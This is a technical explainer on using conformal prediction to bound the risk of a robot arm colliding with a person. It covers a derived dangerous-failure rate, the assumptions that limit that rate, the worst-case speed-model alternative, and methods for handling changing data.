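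Conformal prediction turns these uncertainties into spheres. For every held-out example, the researchers divided the error by σ, the largest standard deviation the network reported for that joint:

score = error / σ

The score is the error divided by σ, so an error of 6 centimetres with a σ of 2 centimetres scores 3. Calibration gives a limit α on this score, and the sphere's radius is α × σ. If α is 5, a joint with a σ of 2 centimetres gets a 10-centimetre sphere, and one with a σ of 6 gets a 30-centimetre sphere. Each joint has its own limit at each of the ten steps, with a coverage target of 99.99%. A joint still gets a small sphere if its predicted position is wrong but its σ is small.

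The software connects the spheres of neighbouring joints and adds the thickness of the body. Between predicted steps, it expands the spheres at 2 m/s, since a hand could move that fast.

Because unfamiliar inputs can break exchangeability, a novelty filter checks the camera picture and the recent movement. If it flags a picture, the software discards the pose and substitutes the one it had predicted for that moment. Discarding the pose without replacing it would stop the system most of the time, because the second network needs 50 poses in a row. With a 5% rejection rate, at least one of the 50 would be missing in 92% of cases (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Substitution cut interruptions by 24% in tests and increased the average position error by 1.9%. However, the researchers didn't calibrate the guarantee on substituted poses.

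The last component is SARA shield, a controller that Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) present in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. Every 4 milliseconds, it checks the robot's next step, and the braking that would follow, against the space the person could occupy.

The robot starts at rest, which is safe, and takes a step only if the controller has already checked a stop that can follow it. By induction, the robot has a checked stop available for as long as it runs, provided that the person stays inside the predicted space.

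### Where 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ comes from

A prediction can fail without hurting anyone, since the person may be nowhere near the arm. Thumm and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers to limit PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour:

PFH_D ≤ N × P(F) × P(D | F)

N is the number of checks in an hour. At one every 4 milliseconds, there are 900,000.

P(F) is the probability that a prediction fails, meaning that at least one joint is outside its sphere in at least one of the ten steps. The researchers measured it on recordings of a person who was not in the training or calibration data. Because consecutive predictions share nearly all their input, they counted far fewer independent examples than predictions. The upper limit on P(F) was 0.013.

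P(D | F) is the probability that a failed prediction leads to a collision that the controller had approved as safe. To estimate it, the researchers took the failed predictions and placed the person at random positions around a simulated robot, 265 billion times in all. Four placements ended in a dangerous collision. The plain rate is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but four events could be a lucky result, so they used an upper limit of about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Multiplying the three numbers gives

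900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The researchers give this bound a confidence level of 99.999%. If either probability were above its limit, the chance of getting results this good would be at most about one in 200,000. These two chances add up to one in 100,000. The confidence level is separate from the 99.99% coverage target for the spheres, and it doesn't mean that 99.999% of working hours are safe.

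The table compares their system with three alternatives. The speed model assumes that every body part could move in any direction at 2 m/s, the ISO 13855 value for a reaching hand.

| How the system draws the regions | Median volume | Joint positions missed, per million | Upper limit on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own uncertainty, no conformal step | 0.011 m³ | 6,800 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |
| Conformal, one limit per joint and step | 0.090 m³ | 160 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
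| Conformal, one limit for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 1 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ISO 13855 speed model | 0.686 m³ | 5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Conformal prediction clearly helps, since without it the limit would be roughly one dangerous failure every 62 hours. The main version's median region is 7.6 times smaller than the speed model's, so the arm can keep working much closer to a person, but its limit on dangerous failures is about six times higher than the speed model's.

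The version with a single limit seems better for a safety function. Its bound is 50 times lower than the main version's, and its median region is still smaller than the speed model's. But the largest 5% of its regions exceed 6.3 cubic metres, about twice the speed model's figure, so the robot would sometimes stop for someone well out of reach.

### How far the bound reaches

The bound applies to people who move like the one person in the test, whose movements come from Human3.6M, a laboratory collection. According to Wei and colleagues, the collection covers seven people and 15 actions, such as eating, phoning and walking a dog. The actions do not include assembly work, such as fastening a bracket to a housing while wearing work gloves.

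Even in the laboratory, the spheres missed 160 joint positions per million, when they were supposed to miss at most 100. The researchers had calibrated them on one person and tested them on another, and the difference between two people in the same collection may have been enough to weaken the guarantee. They had also removed every test movement faster than 2 m/s, to match the speed model's assumption. A worker snatching a hand away from a falling bracket could exceed that speed.

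The 265 billion placements reuse the 436 failed predictions from the test, so each one appears about 600 million times in different positions. This is a good way to find out how often those failures would matter. It can't reveal a kind of failure that this person's movements never caused, and the 99.999% confidence doesn't cover that possibility.

The result also depends on how long the person is in the arm's path. In the simulation, someone is always within 10 metres of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If danger rises in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes an hour would push the bound above the PL d limit. At 30 minutes, which is plausible for a worker who takes parts from the arm all day, the bound would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, in the range for PL a. The version with a single limit would stay within the PL d range even at 30 minutes.

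The system assumes that exactly one person is present, so it treats a picture with nobody in it as unfamiliar instead of as an empty floor. If it fails to detect the only worker, the filter therefore triggers. With two workers, the system could track one and overlook the other without any alarm. The researchers defer the case of people entering or leaving the workspace to future work, although this happens constantly in a factory.

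#### Tigers and failed predictions

The image novelty filter distinguished people from tigers almost perfectly, and the movement filter had an AUROC of 0.9858 against recordings with shuffled frames. But filtering removed only two of Thumm and colleagues' 436 failed predictions. The bound was 9.48 × 10⁻⁷ without filtering and 9.50 × 10⁻⁷ with it.

The researchers had set the filter to reject roughly 10% of familiar inputs. If it rejected a similar share of the test inputs, rejecting a tenth at random would have removed about 44 of the failures. The likely explanation is that the failures happened on ordinary-looking inputs, such as when someone suddenly changed direction, which a novelty filter isn't designed to flag. The researchers point out that the filter could still be crucial in other settings. This test contained few unfamiliar inputs, so it offers little evidence about how the filter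 would handle gloves or unusual postures.

The filter also takes time. On a powerful desktop computer, the whole calculation took a median of 66 milliseconds, longer than the 40 milliseconds between camera pictures. The two novelty checks took 45 of those 66 milliseconds. At the combined speed of 2.6 m/s from the earlier example cell, a person and an arm move 17 centimetres closer together during the calculation. A safety function must allow for its longest delay, not just its median, and the team lists real-time guarantees as future work.

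Finally, the calculated bound doesn't apply to the system that stopped the arm for a person in every live test. The bound is for two colour cameras whose views the software combines geometrically, but the live system used one camera with a built-in depth sensor.

As Thumm and colleagues acknowledge, the bound is "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d, and their single-channel system would still fall short of Category 3. The method is still useful, because a supplier could repeat the calculation with its own cameras, dozens of workers and realistic working positions, and get a much more informative result.

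### Assuming the worst about movement

An older approach avoids predicting behaviour at all. It takes a person's measured position and assumes they could move in any direction at top speed. If the measurement may be wrong by e, arrives after a delay t_d, and the robot needs a time t_s to stop, each body part could be anywhere within a radius of

r = e + v(t_d + t_s)

With an error of 5 centimetres, a delay of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a speed v of 1.6 m/s, r is 0.69 metres. The model needs no calibration data about behaviour, so exchangeability doesn't matter. A worker who stumbles or does something nobody has recorded is still inside the sphere.

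It has its own conditions. In 2024, Thumm and colleagues assumed that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, the standard's walking speed. With the standard's speed of 2 m/s for a reaching hand, the radius in the example becomes 0.85 metres. They also assumed that the person's position can be measured with limited error and delay, and used a motion-tracking system to meet this condition in their experiments.

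A camera network may not meet this condition. If the network places a worker half a metre from their true position, the worst-case sphere has the wrong centre, and if the network misses the worker, there is no sphere. The ISO 13855 row in the table has this weakness because the speed model used positions from the same learned pose estimator. According to the 2024 paper, the method also works with laser scanners, which would remove the dependence on training images but provide less information about the person's posture.

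Worst-case reasoning can also allow gentle contact. The 2024 controller checks whether the arm could trap a body part, for example because the gap between the arm and a table is narrower than a forearm. If so, it limits the arm's energy to the much lower threshold for clamping. This method again requires the person's location and assumes that people don't throw themselves against the robot.

### Methods for changing data

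Researchers have several ways to adapt conformal prediction to data that change, each with a new condition in place of exchangeability.

If engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can give more weight to the examples that have become more common. Suppose the two largest of the nine errors, 6 and 11 centimetres, came from gloved hands. If the share of gloved hands then rises from two in nine to one in two, each gloved example gets a weight of 2.25 and each bare one a weight of 0.64. This raises the radius for 80% coverage from 6 to 11 centimetres. But weighting can't help with a type of glove that appears in none of the examples.

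A second approach puts a limit on how large the change could be. Angelopoulos and Bates give a result that, with equal weights, comes to roughly

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − 2δ

where δ is the most that the change could alter the probability of any event. If one approach in 1,000 now involves a new kind of glove, δ is at most 0.001. For a 90% target, the guarantee barely moves, to 89.8%. For a 99.99% target, the permitted error rate rises from 0.01% to 0.21%, which is 21 times as high. Guarantees strict enough for safety are therefore the ones that a small change damages most.

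Engineers can compensate by making the regions larger. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep the extra margin small by measuring a condition that drives the change, such as traffic density or visibility, and generating artificial calibration data to match, an approach they tested in simulation. In a robot cell, a light meter could measure the dimming from a failing lamp, but no simple sensor measures how unusual a glove is. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use unlabelled images from the new setting, which are easier to collect than labelled ones. Their method reduced the loss of coverage in image tests, again with larger prediction sets.

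*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method that widens the prediction regions after a miss and narrows them after a success. Over long periods it reaches the chosen coverage however the data change. This suits a forecast that someone can check later and correct without harm. Near a robot, a 99% target would allow 100 misses in a row among 10,000 predictions, and the arm might hit someone during the first few. The method also requires checking afterwards whether each prediction was right. If the same network supplies the answer and keeps putting the wrist in the wrong place, the system will record those misses as successes.

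Widening the regions can also make them useless. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19 data, reports coverage near the 90% target during validation and from 12% to 100% afterwards. The adaptive method restored average coverage under severe shift, but its prediction sets became much less informative. The equivalent for a robot is a region that fills the cell and keeps the arm stopped. Two standard tests for changes in the data raised an alarm on every task, even where coverage had held up, so an engineer couldn't use them to identify which guarantees had failed.

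The robot itself can cause the change. With smaller regions, the arm comes closer to a worker before it slows down. The worker may respond by leaning away or, after a few weeks without incident, by paying less attention. The calibration data then describe how people moved around a more cautious robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) recalibrates repeatedly as people adjust and gives conditions under which this process stabilizes.

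In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) aim for safety throughout a series of changes to the robot's behaviour, not just after the last one. They start with a region large enough to be safe, collect new data after each change, and add a margin for how people might react to the next. The margin depends on a fixed limit on how strongly a person's movement can respond to the robot's. They tested the method with a simulated pedestrian and a drone, where they could write that limit into the model, but a factory would have to establish it for its own workers.
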